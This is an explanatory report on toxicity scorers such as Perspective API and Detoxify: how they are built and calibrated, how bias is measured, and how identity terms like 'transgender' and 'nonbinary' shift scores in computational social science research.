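# Disparities in toxicity scores for non-binary and gender-diverse people, and their consequences for computational social science

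## Toxicity scores and how social scientists use them

A toxicity score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, which roughly means rude or hurtful enough to spoil a conversation. The score comes from a classifier, a statistical model trained on examples that people judged by hand. In this report, "scorer" means any classifier that produces toxicity scores. Publishers and platforms use scorers to moderate comments, and social scientists use them to measure hostility in collections of posts too large for a team to read.

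The scores are less trustworthy for some people than for others. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes early tests in which the makers of the best-known scorer found that it rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Dorn, Mokhberian and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions*, found higher scores for tweets from people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles than for tweets from people who list only "she" or "he". Such a difference may come from scoring errors or from a real difference in language, and the conclusions of studies that treat the scores as data depend on which it is.

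### One post through a scorer

*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) studies chatbots that intervene with users who post toxic comments. It includes a random sample of comments that moderators had removed. One begins "How stupid are these politicians!!" and goes on to demand that opportunities be given on merit alone. The study used Perspective API, which takes text and returns a number, and this comment scored 0.83.

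To use that score to classify a text as toxic or not, a researcher picks a threshold above which texts count as toxic. The comment about politicians counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9. A shorter comment from the same sample, which swears directly at another user, scores 0.93 and counts as toxic at both thresholds.

Perspective scores a comment from its words alone, without information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before it, so an insult between friends gets the same score as the same insult from a stranger. Hartmann and colleagues add that it scores only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation.

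### Perspective API and Detoxify

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, opened Perspective API in 2017 as a free web service. (An API lets one program send requests to another.) It scores toxicity and narrower attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day. It will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

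In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. This definition is broader than hate speech, which targets people for a characteristic such as race or gender, but it fits a politely worded attack on a minority poorly. Hartmann and colleagues also dispute that toxicity drives readers away, citing an experiment in which people spent less time on social media once toxic posts had disappeared from their feeds.

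Crowd raters, online workers who judge one comment after another, apply this definition, and the model learns from their judgements. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that Jigsaw's raters choose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic" for each comment. According to a copy of Jigsaw's documentation on the website of the software project ModsysML, three to ten raters judge each comment, and the share who find it toxic becomes its label. If six out of ten raters find a comment toxic, its label is 0.6. Training then adjusts the model's weights until its outputs come close to the labels.

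In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) introduced the model behind the service in its later years. The model reads text as bytes (one per character in English) rather than using a fixed vocabulary. It combines neighbouring bytes into blocks of one to four and learns how much weight to give each block size at each position. A transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots, converts the result into a list of numbers, which a final layer reduces to a single value between 0 and 1. Before training on labelled data, the model learned to fill in missing stretches of text, half of them from a collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. The labelled data contained 38 million records and was heavily skewed towards English. Because the model works on characters, it handles misspellings and emojis better than its predecessor.

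Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative, which researchers can download and run on their own computers. Its developers at Unitary, a content-moderation company, built it because none of the models from Jigsaw's three public competitions seemed to be available to others. They trained one model on the data from each competition. The data came from about 160,000 comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, which Jigsaw had asked 5,000 crowd workers to rate, and the 1.8 million comments that Borkan and colleagues describe, from a commenting platform that closed in 2017. Detoxify therefore still depends on Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and its raters' judgments, although it doesn't use Jigsaw's software.

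Dorn and colleagues used Detoxify's *unbiased* model, which comes from a competition that rewarded entrants for limiting false alarms on comments that mention identities. Despite its name, the model was trained and evaluated on a limited set of identities, which Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta* page lists as men, women, gay and lesbian people, Christians, Jews, Muslims, Black people, white people and people with a mental illness. Transgender people are missing because only identities with more than 500 examples in the test data qualified. Non-binary people could hardly have qualified, because the raters' form offered "Transgender" and "Other gender" but no non-binary option.

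A single word can largely determine a toxicity score. The sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" insults no one, but Detoxify's developers report in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* that it scores 99.7 per cent. Without the word "stupid", it scores 0.05 per cent.

### What a score of 0.7 means

According to Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub thread, eight in ten people would perceive a comment with a score of 0.8 as toxic. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) interpret scores the same way in *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts*, their study of Twitter and Reddit, where a score of 0.7 means that seven in ten people would perceive the text as toxic.

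The training labels are indeed shares of raters, so the reading is not absurd. But a score is a prediction of such a share, and predictions go astray on texts unlike the training data. There is also a problem of proportions. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic and half were not, and ordinary discussions look nothing like that. Suppose a score *s* gives the correct probability of toxicity on the balanced set. In a collection where only a share *b* of the texts is toxic, and where the toxic and the harmless texts otherwise resemble those in the balanced set, Bayes' rule gives the probability as

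*sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)).

Raters labelled 8 per cent of the 1.8 million comments in Borkan and colleagues' dataset as toxic. With *s* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.08, the formula gives about 0.17, or one comment in six.

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, sampled 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British general election, spread evenly across the range of Perspective scores. Five trained annotators judged each tweet by Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, without seeing its score. At a score of about 0.7, the probability that a majority of the annotators called the tweet toxic was only about 0.2.

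That figure comes from one kind of tweet, an older version of the model and five university-educated annotators under 31. The annotators often disagreed, with the most lenient finding 12 toxic tweets in the sample and the strictest 103. A different panel would have produced a different curve, so the meaning of "seven readers in ten" depends on which readers are counted. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ respondents were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic.

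The scores did much better as a ranking. In the same election sample, a randomly chosen toxic tweet outscored a randomly chosen harmless one about 90 per cent of the time. A higher score therefore usually indicates a more objectionable text, but a score twice as high does not mean the text is twice as likely to be toxic, or twice as bad.

Choosing a threshold is awkward because no score marks a natural border between toxic and non-toxic text. Jigsaw recommends that social scientists who study harassment experiment with 0.7 or 0.9. Dorn and colleagues chose 0.9, while *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of online support for victims of technology-facilitated abuse, counts everything above 0.5 as toxic. The choice can change results a good deal when toxic texts are rare. Ivan Lewis, a parliamentary candidate in the data of Vidgen and colleagues, received about 3,700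 tweets during the campaign, of which ten scored above 0.7 and two above 0.8.

Researchers can avoid the threshold by averaging the raw scores, but averages are hard to interpret because most texts score close to zero and a few score much higher. *The Tone of Awareness* (2026) found this pattern in Detoxify scores for TikTok posts about mental health. A difference in averages between two groups may therefore come from a few extreme texts or from tiny shifts across thousands of texts that no reader would find offensive.

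### From scores to findings

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers on Perspective and found 50 that used it to measure online discourse in computational social science, the branch of social research that works with large digital datasets. Such a study can use the score at several points.

The simplest use of a toxicity score is as the outcome variable, the quantity that a study tries to explain. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) tests whether accounts that post in a coordinated way are more toxic than others. The study averages the scores of each user's tweets, so that the most active accounts do not dominate, and then estimates how often a randomly chosen coordinated user scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Experiments also use the score as an outcome. In *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026), a social media experiment, two treatment groups wrote posts with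 slightly lower toxicity scores than the control group did, while their comments showed no significant difference. Average scores were low in every group. When effects are this small, a scorer whose errors differ between the compared groups could easily distort the result.

Toxicity scores can also be used as an explanatory variable. In *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023) analysed 57 million comments on the personal discussion pages of 8.5 million editors. They measured how an editor's number of active days changed between the 100 days before a toxic comment and the 100 days after it, then subtracted the change for similarly active editors who had received a non-toxic comment. On the English Wikipedia, a toxic comment was associated with a loss of 1.2 active days per editor. In this design, a scoring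 error puts an editor into the wrong group. Smirnov and colleagues warn against comparing the six language editions in their study, since the same threshold may not mean the same thing in each language.

Other studies use toxicity scores to choose which texts to include. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, studied whether hate speech increased after Elon Musk bought Twitter. They collected posts containing terms from a list of slurs and similar words, then discarded every post with a Perspective toxicity score below 0.7, along with posts that scored above 0.3 for sexually explicit content. In a hand check, 44 of 100 random posts were clearly harmful before this filtering and 91 of 100 after it. The remaining mistakes were mostly posts that condemned a slur, posts by people who used a slur for themselves without contempt, and pornographic posts, many of them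 by trans sex workers. These percentages alone are not enough to calculate how many harmful posts the filter removed, because that also depends on how many posts it removed in total.

### Gender and pronouns in the data

A transgender person has a gender that differs from the sex recorded at birth. A non-binary person is neither exclusively a man nor exclusively a woman. The groups overlap because many, but not all, non-binary people call themselves transgender. Many other transgender people are women or men. "Gender-diverse" is an umbrella term for both groups, though some studies use "gender-queer" instead.

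Tweets don't record the author's gender, so older methods guessed it from names or writing, usually as one of two options. Researchers can instead use the pronouns in a profile, such as "she/her" or "they/them", which users choose themselves and a program can find in millions of profiles. Dorn and colleagues searched a collection of more than two billion tweets about Covid-19 and found 2,066,165 users who listed pronouns. They put users with the same set of pronouns into one pronoun group and kept the eight groups that were large enough. About 392,000 people, 19 per cent of those in the eight groups, listed "they" or "xe", alone or with other pronouns.

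Dorn and colleagues stress that pronouns do not establish anyone's gender. The method misses non-binary people who list no pronouns, who may well include those who most fear harassment. It also misses pronouns outside the search list, and "ze", though on the list, appears in none of the eight groups. Someone who writes "she/they" may be a woman who is comfortable with either. The largest gap is transgender women and men, who often list "she/her" or "he/him" and are then counted in the binary baseline groups. The evidence therefore applies to people who display non-binary pronouns and cannot simply be generalized to transgender people as a whole.

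### Texts about, by and addressed to gender-diverse people

Toxicity scores can differ for gender-diverse people in three comparisons, each of which needs its own data. To find texts *about* gender-diverse people, researchers search for identity terms, which are words that name a group, such as "transgender" or "nonbinary", or ask raters which groups a comment mentions. Borkan and colleagues used raters for 450,000 comments. The identity term is part of the text being scored, so it can affect the score directly.

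For texts *by* gender-diverse people, researchers group the texts using the author's profile, which the scorer never receives. If tweets from a "they/xe" group score higher than tweets from a "he" group, the difference must come from the wording, which might contain more hostility, slang or swearing, or cover other topics. Dorn and colleagues had nearly 3.9 million tweets for this comparison.

Texts *addressed to* gender-diverse people are usually replies, so the relevant profile is the recipient's. There is less evidence on these texts. Dorn and colleagues gathered 95,381 replies to a sample of 100 users from each pronoun group before changes at Twitter restricted their access.

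One exchange can fall under all three headings. A non-binary user's post about being non-binary is both by and about a gender-diverse person, and a stranger's reply of "grow up, clown" is addressed to one but contains no identity term. An explanation for the first text's score may not apply to the second. If strangers send one group more abuse, an accurate scorer would give the replies to that group a higher average score.

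## When a difference in scores is an error

A score gap is the raw difference in toxicity scores between two groups of texts, either in average score or in the share of texts above a threshold. Dorn and colleagues found a score gap between pronoun groups. An error gap is a difference between two groups in how often the scorer is wrong. Researchers can compute a score gap from the scores alone, but for an error gap they also need human labels, which are people's judgements of the same texts, to check the scores against.

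A score gap and an error gap can each occur without the other. If one group posts more insults, an accurate scorer will give that group higher average scores without making more errors on its texts. If the scorer misses many of that group's insults, its errors can hide the real difference, and the two groups' average scores will look the same.

Once a study has set a threshold, a scorer can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-toxic texts it marks as toxic. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic texts it misses. The true positive rate (TPR), equal to 1 − FNR, is the share of toxic texts it correctly marks as toxic. Raising the threshold lowers the FPR but raises the FNR.

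### From error rates to a measured difference

Let *p* be the true toxic share of a group's texts. The scorer catches a fraction TPR of these toxic texts. It also wrongly marks a fraction FPR of the rest, which make up 1 − *p* of the total. The measured toxic share *m* is the sum of the two:

*m* = TPR · *p* + FPR · (1 − *p*).

This example uses invented numbers. Groups A and B both have a true toxic share of 2 per cent, and the scorer correctly flags 70 per cent of the toxic texts in each. It wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of A's harmless texts and 2 per cent of B's. The measured share is 0.70 × 0.02 + 0.005 × 0.98 = 1.89 per cent for A and 0.70 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.36 per cent for B. Group B appears 78 per cent more toxic than A, although there is no true difference.

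A false positive rate of 2 per cent applies to the 98 per cent of B's texts that are not toxic, so the extra 1.5 percentage points add 1.47 points to B's measured share. Catching all of B's toxic texts instead of 70 per cent of them would add only 0.6 points. False positives matter this much wherever toxic texts are rare, as on Twitter, where harmful content makes up at most 3 per cent of tweets according to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022).

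A real difference can produce the same result. If the scorer has the same error rates for both groups but 4.12 per cent of B's texts are toxic, the measured share for B is again 3.36 per cent. The table also includes a case in which B's texts are toxic twice as often as A's, but the scorer detects B's toxic texts at half the rate it detects A's, so the groups look alike.

| Invented case | True toxic share | TPR | FPR | Measured share | Marked texts that are toxic |
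|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2% | 70% | 0.5% | 1.89% | 74% |
| Group B, more false positives | 2% | 70% | 2% | 3.36% | 42% |
| Group B, more toxic texts | 4.12% | 70% | 0.5% | 3.36% | 86% |
| Group B, more toxic texts and more misses | 4% | 35% | 0.5% | 1.88% | 74% |

Researchers can't tell the second row from the third by analysing the measured shares. Collecting more tweets doesn't help, because a larger sample reduces random error but repeats the scorer's errors. Someone has to read some of the texts. Reading only those the scorer marked would be enough, since 42 per cent of them are toxic in one row and 86 per cent in the other. The last row is harder to detect because its marked texts look just like group A's. Its unmarked texts differ, with about 26 in 1,000 toxic, compared with 6 in 1,000 for group A.

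Published comparisons often don't establish whether a difference in scores is an error. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) uses Perspective scores to compare comments from political and non-political Reddit forums, and acknowledges that nobody knows whether Perspective's errors differ between the two.

### Measures that avoid a single threshold

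Because error rates depend on the threshold, Borkan and colleagues proposed five measures that use the scores themselves. The measures compare texts that mention a given identity (the subgroup) with all other texts (the background), and use human labels to divide each set into toxic and non-toxic texts.

Three of the measures are versions of the AUC, short for "area under the curve". An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. It is 1 if the scorer always ranks the pair correctly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. The versions differ in where the two texts come from:

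- For the **subgroup AUC**, both texts come from the subgroup. A low value means that the scorer has trouble telling toxic from harmless texts about that group.
- For the **BPSN AUC** ("background positive, subgroup negative"), the toxic text comes from the background and the harmless one from the subgroup. A low value means that harmless texts about the group often outscore toxic texts about other things, which leads to false positives.
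- For the **BNSP AUC** ("background negative, subgroup positive"), the harmless text comes from the background and the toxic one from the subgroup. A low value means that toxic texts about the group often score below harmless texts about other things, which leads to false negatives.

The other two measures, the average equality gaps (AEGs), compare texts with the same label. For the positive AEG, take one toxic text from the background and one from the subgroup at random:

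positive AEG = ½ − P(the background text scores higher).

The negative AEG does the same with two non-toxic texts. "Positive" and "negative" refer to the labels of the texts, not to the sign of the result. Both measures run from −0.5 to 0.5. A value of 0 means either text is equally likely to score higher, and a value above 0 means the subgroup's texts tend to score higher.

Borkan and colleagues tried the measures on simulated scores. In the cases below, the scores of toxic and non-toxic background texts stay well separated, while the subgroup's scores change.

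| Simulated subgroup scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly higher | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Much higher | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Much lower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Toxic texts lower, harmless texts higher | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| More spread out, without overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

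A slight upward shift barely affects the AUCs, because some threshold still separates nearly all toxic texts from harmless ones in both sets, but it shows clearly in the AEGs. Borkan and colleagues say that such a shift may not be a problem in every use, and a moderator who picks the right threshold can ignore it. But if a social scientist averages raw scores, the subgroup's average will be higher even if its true share of toxic texts is the same.

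In the last row, all five measures are close to their ideal values although the subgroup's scores are more spread out. A study with a very high threshold could still count more texts from the subgroup, because more of their scores lie at the extremes. Measures that cover all thresholds can miss an error at the threshold a study uses.

A real model's BPSN AUC can improve even as the model gives more harmless comments very high toxicity scores. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a small language model on comments from Borkan and colleagues' dataset. Giving extra weight to rare groups of comments raised the BPSN AUC for comments that mention gay and lesbian people from 0.80 to 0.92. But the share of harmless comments in this group that scored above 0.9 also rose, from zero to 6.4 per cent, because a few scores jumped to the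 top while most moved towards zero. Anyone who planned to use a threshold of 0.9 would have been better off with the model that had the lower BPSN AUC. The test set held only 129 comments about gay and lesbian people, so the increase represents a handful of texts, but the same pattern appeared in comments that mention Muslims or white people.

Another way to compare groups is to check calibration, meaning whether a given score corresponds to the same probability of toxicity in each group. Surana sorted comments into 15 bands by score and compared each band's average score with its share of toxic comments. For the model with ordinary training, the two differed by about 1 percentage point on average in comments that mention no identity, and by almost 10 points in those that mention gay and lesbian people. Some of that contrast is probably noise. The measure ignores the direction of the differences,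 so chance variation inflates it, and does so far more for the 129 comments that mention gay and lesbian people than for the 18,217 that mention no identity.

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) compared platforms using crowd workers' labels for more than 1,100 comments from each of Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, all about news stories. At a Perspective score of 0.5, a YouTube comment was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter comment. Counting comments above a threshold, or adding up their scores as if they were probabilities, would therefore misstate the difference between the platforms. Likewise, the same score may not indicate the same probability of toxicity in tweets from two pronoun groups.

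### Swapping one word

Researchers can look for errors in the scores of texts about a group without first collecting labels. They replace only the identity term in a sentence and compare the scores of the two versions. The altered sentence is called a counterfactual. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) reports that a toxicity model rated "Some people are gay" as 98 per cent likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" as 2 per cent likely. Both sentences are harmless, so the 96-point gap is an error.

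To turn this into a measure, they create variants *x*′ of a text *x* by swapping in other identity terms, and average the absolute difference in scores:

gap(*x*) = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)|,

where *f* is the score. The average of these gaps over all texts that contain an identity term describes the scorer as a whole. Because the differences are absolute, the result shows how strongly the terms affect the score but not which group gets the higher scores.

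The test works only if the swap does not change whether the text is toxic. Swapping "gay" for "straight" in "That's so gay" does change it, because only "gay" is a common insult, so a scorer that gave both sentences the same score would be wrong. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, swapped people's names instead of identity terms and met the same problem, since comparing someone to Hitler is more likely to be toxic than comparing them to Gandhi.

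A swap can therefore show that a word raises the score, but people have to judge whether it should. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, inserted words into 33 template sentences, such as "I am going to the movies with a person", and scored the results with Perspective API. Insults raised the scores of nearly all sentences. Words like "muslim" and "feminist" also raised scores, mostly for sentences that had initially scored in the middle of the range. To find out which of these effects were errors, they asked people in each of the seven countries studied how offensive the words were.

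Researchers have tried several ways of excluding swaps that change the meaning. Garg, Perot and colleagues focus on comments that raters have labelled non-toxic. They reason that an attack based on a stereotype often loses its force when it names another group, while a harmless comment usually stays harmless. This is sensible, but it makes the test depend on human labels again. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) automates the selection by using sentence likelihood to discard swaps that drastically alter the meaning. Likelihood is an imperfect guide for rare words, since a sentence with "nonbinary" may be unlikely only because few people write the word.

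*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to rewrite whole comments. In one example, a comment that begins "Some people are born transgender" and questions why this is a matter of left or right becomes a comment about people who are born left-handed. Human raters then check whether the new text is fluent, whether it still refers to the original group, whether it deserves the same toxicity label and how close it is in meaning to the original. This allows more natural comparisons than single-word swaps but requires more human work.

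Almost any edit changes a score a little, so a small difference after a swap may have nothing to do with the group. *Compared to What?* (2026), which deals with similar tests of chatbots and other large language models, recommends comparing the effect of a swap with the effect of edits that preserve the meaning. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), "Being LGBTQIA+ is fun" received an average score of 0.31 from commercial moderation services and "Being Straight is fun" received 0.25. The difference of 0.06 could be a bias against LGBTQ+ people, but changing "fun" to "great" might change the score as much. In the same set of examples, the sentence about being white scored 0.12 higher than the one about being Asian.

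Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 real comments from each of four online sources and replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial people. The highest and lowest toxicity scores for the same comment differed by more than 0.10 on average. Depending on the threshold, this was enough to change the label of roughly 10 to 40 per cent of the comments marked as toxic.

Swap tests are of little use for texts written by or addressed to gender-diverse people. Replacing "they/them" with "she/her" in a profile would leave every score unchanged, since the scorer takes only the text as input. Errors could come from the way people write, which no single word represents. Even for texts about a group, passing a swap test does not guarantee equal error rates. A scorer might give the word "transgender" no weight and still misjudge comments about transgender people because of the topics and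 expressions that tend to appear with it.

### Why "unbiased" needs a stated criterion

Definitions of an unbiased scorer all require something to be equal across groups, but they differ on what. Demographic parity, for example, requires equal measured shares, so it treats every score gap as bias. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, sorted 22 existing measures of bias into a common scheme. They note that measures based on the scores of all texts test for demographic parity, while the same measures limited to texts with one label test whether the scorer treats equally toxic texts alike.

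False positive and false negative rates, calibration, the three AUCs and the two AEGs all require human labels. Whoever writes an artificial test sentence supplies its label. Only the score gap and the swap test can be calculated from scores alone, and the swap test still relies on someone's judgement that the swap preserved the meaning. Disagreements about the labels are a separate problem.

Demographic parity is a poor standard if the groups' texts really differ in toxicity. In Borkan and colleagues' dataset, raters found 8 per cent of all comments toxic, but 21 per cent of those that mention transgender people. The raters may have misjudged some, and a model had preselected some of the comments they checked for identities. Still, comments about a frequently attacked group plausibly include more attacks. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) also uses toxic comments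 to test a method for estimating under-reported events, and finds some of the highest rates in comments about transgender people.

Requiring equal accuracy seems more reasonable, but accuracy can mean different things. One candidate is equal error rates. Another is equal precision, where precision is the share of marked texts that are really toxic (the last column of the invented example). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows how they are connected:

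FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) · (1 − precision)/precision · (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different true shares of toxic texts, the equation gives them different false positive rates. In the invented example, group A and the version of group B with more toxic texts have equal error rates, but precision is 74 per cent for A and 86 per cent for B. The scorer would have to mark 1.05 per cent of B's harmless texts as toxic, instead of 0.5 per cent, to lower B's precision to 74 per cent while still catching 70 per cent of its toxic texts.

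Chouldechova's example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Journalists at ProPublica called the score biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be rated high-risk as white defendants who did not. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was about equally precise for both groups, and both sides' figures were correct.

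*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result without a threshold. Applied to toxicity, the three requirements are that scores are calibrated in each group, that toxic texts have the same average score in both groups, and that non-toxic texts also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the same share of texts is truly toxic in both groups or the scorer makes perfect predictions. They can approximately hold only if one of these conditions approximately holds.

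A gap in error rates can arise even when a scorer applies the same standard to every group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains why, with examples from criminal justice. Suppose each score is the exact probability that a text is toxic, and texts that score above 0.7 are flagged. One group writes many borderline texts that score around 0.75, and a quarter of these are harmless. Another group's texts nearly all score close to 0 or 1. The first group will have a higher false positive rate, although every score is correct. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) likewise argues against treating equal false positive rates as a test of fairness.

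That objection matters for deciding whether a scorer is unfair, but less for deciding whether it is a good measuring instrument. Unequal error rates distort a comparison of measured shares whatever their cause. What a study needs depends on how it reports its result. With equal error rates, the measured difference between two groups is

*m*<sub>B</sub> − *m*<sub>A</sub> = (TPR − FPR) · (*p*<sub>B</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub>).

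The measured difference is smaller than the true one, but it keeps its direction as long as the scorer flags toxic texts at a higher rate than harmless ones. In the invented example, a true difference of 2.12 percentage points is measured as 1.47 points, and a group that is 2.06 times as toxic is measured as 1.78 times as toxic. If precision and true positive rates were equal across the groups, the measured ratio would be correct, because each group's measured share would be its true share multiplied by the same number. A claim that one group's posts are "twice as toxic" therefore requires a different kind of equality between groups from a claim about percentage points.

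## Texts that name transgender and non-binary identities

In early versions of Perspective API, harmless sentences with the word "transgender" scored higher for toxicity than most harmless sentences about other groups, while those with the word "nonbinary" scored lower. Most later tests put both words into a broader category such as "LGBT", so the evidence on non-binary terms is old and limited.

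### How identity terms came to raise scores

Users noticed soon after Perspective's launch that a harmless sentence could score high because it named a group. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (Jiang and Vosoughi, 2020) lists scores from August 2017: 0.20 for "I am a man", 0.42 for "I am a woman", 0.57 for "I am a gay man" and 0.87 for "I am a gay black woman". The list has no sentence about a transgender or non-binary person.

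Jigsaw's own researchers traced the problem to the training data. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) examined a classifier they had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 per cent of all comments. If a word appears mainly in toxic comments, giving it a high weight brings a model's outputs closer to the raters' labels. That weight would also produce errors on harmless comments containing the word, but the data had too few of them to offset the gain.

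The model could have learned this bias even if the raters made no mistakes. Jigsaw's explanation, as Jiang and Vosoughi describe it, is that most of the labels were correct in context, but the training data contained too few harmless uses of identity terms. Length probably added to the problem, because toxic comments tended to be short, and a sentence like "I am a gay man" resembled them in length as well as vocabulary.

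"Transgender" was a much milder case than "gay". It appeared in 0.04 per cent of toxic comments and 0.02 per cent of all comments. These frequencies can be turned into the share of comments with a given word that are toxic:

P(toxic | word) = P(word | toxic) · P(toxic) / P(word).

In Dixon and colleagues' test set, 9.6 per cent of comments were toxic. If the same share holds for the training data, about 58 per cent of comments with "gay" were toxic, 48 per cent of those with "queer" and 19 per cent of those with "transgender". Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* attributes Perspective's false positives to training data in which most comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were labelled toxic. By these estimates, that is true of "gay" in the Wikipedia comments but not of "transgender". The estimate for "transgender" is uncertain because the word appeared in only 0.02 per cent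 of the training data, or about 26 comments, of which perhaps five were toxic.

### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the dataset. The passages contained the identity terms that appeared most disproportionately in toxic comments. They added enough for each term's balance of toxic and harmless examples to match that of the whole dataset, for short and long comments separately. They assumed that encyclopedia text was harmless, and a check of 1,000 examples found that 99.5 per cent were. They also trained a control model with 4,620 random passages added, to test whether any extra text would have helped.

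They tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic. They made these by inserting identity terms, including "transgender", "trans" and "nonbinary", into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". They added up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate. The targeted passages reduced this sum by 29 per cent, while the random passages increased it by 5 per cent. The model ranked ordinary comments about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.959 instead of 0.960.

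The remedy therefore worked only partly, and it depends on someone choosing the right list of words, because a term that nobody thinks to check gets no extra examples.

Removing comments about identities from the training data works less well. In *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, Bikkanur and Zorian (2019) trained the language model BERT twice on equal numbers of comments, once with a normal mixture and once without comments that mention identities. The second model less often scored harmless comments about gay and lesbian people above toxic comments about other things (the BPSN AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.94). But it had not been trained on attacks on gay and lesbian people, so it was worse at telling toxic comments about them from harmless ones (the subgroup AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.82). The subgroup AUC also fell for six of the other eight groups and stayed the same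 for two. The nine groups are the ones Unitary lists for Detoxify's *unbiased* model, so they also leave out transgender people.

### "Transgender" and "nonbinary" in two versions of Perspective

Borkan and colleagues compared Perspective's original model, TOXICITY@1, with TOXICITY@6, a later model that Jigsaw had trained with Dixon and colleagues' remedy. They tested both on 77,000 template sentences with 50 identity terms. Since only the term changes within a template, the test comes close to isolating the effect of a word.

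Here the negative average equality gap (AEG) compares harmless sentences containing one term with harmless sentences containing any of the other 49. Ignoring ties, adding ½ to the gap gives the probability that a random sentence with that term scores higher than a random sentence with one of the others. For a term with no effect of its own, this probability would be near 50 per cent.

| Term | Negative AEG, original model | Negative AEG, later model | Chance of scoring higher, original model | Chance of scoring higher, later model |
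|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.48 | 0.47 | 98% | 97% |
| transgender | 0.41 | 0.32 | 91% | 82% |
| bisexual | 0.35 | 0.41 | 85% | 91% |
| trans | 0.29 | 0.16 | 79% | 66% |
| queer | 0.28 | 0.38 | 78% | 88% |
| nonbinary | −0.062 | −0.31 | 44% | 19% |
| male | −0.11 | −0.25 | 39% | 25% |

A harmless sentence with "transgender" received a higher toxicity score than a harmless sentence about another group 91 per cent of the time in the original model and 82 per cent in the later one. For "nonbinary", the figure fell from 44 to 19 per cent. These models penalised "transgender" and, less strongly, "trans", but not every gender-diverse term, since "nonbinary" was among those with low scores.

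"Trans" and "transgender" mean nearly the same, but their chances of scoring higher differed by 16 percentage points in the later model. In research that collects posts by keyword, posts found by searching for "transgender" would therefore have looked more toxic than posts found by searching for "trans", even if both sets were equally harmless. A comparison of posts about transgender people with posts about non-binary people would have been even more distorted.

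The percentages are based on the order of the scores, so they don't measure how many points a word added. The BPSN AUC gives some idea of the size of the effect. A harmless sentence with "transgender" scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group in 7 per cent of pairs in the original model and in 1 per cent in the later one. With a well-chosen threshold, the later model would have separated nearly all of these simple sentences correctly, although average raw scores would still have differed.

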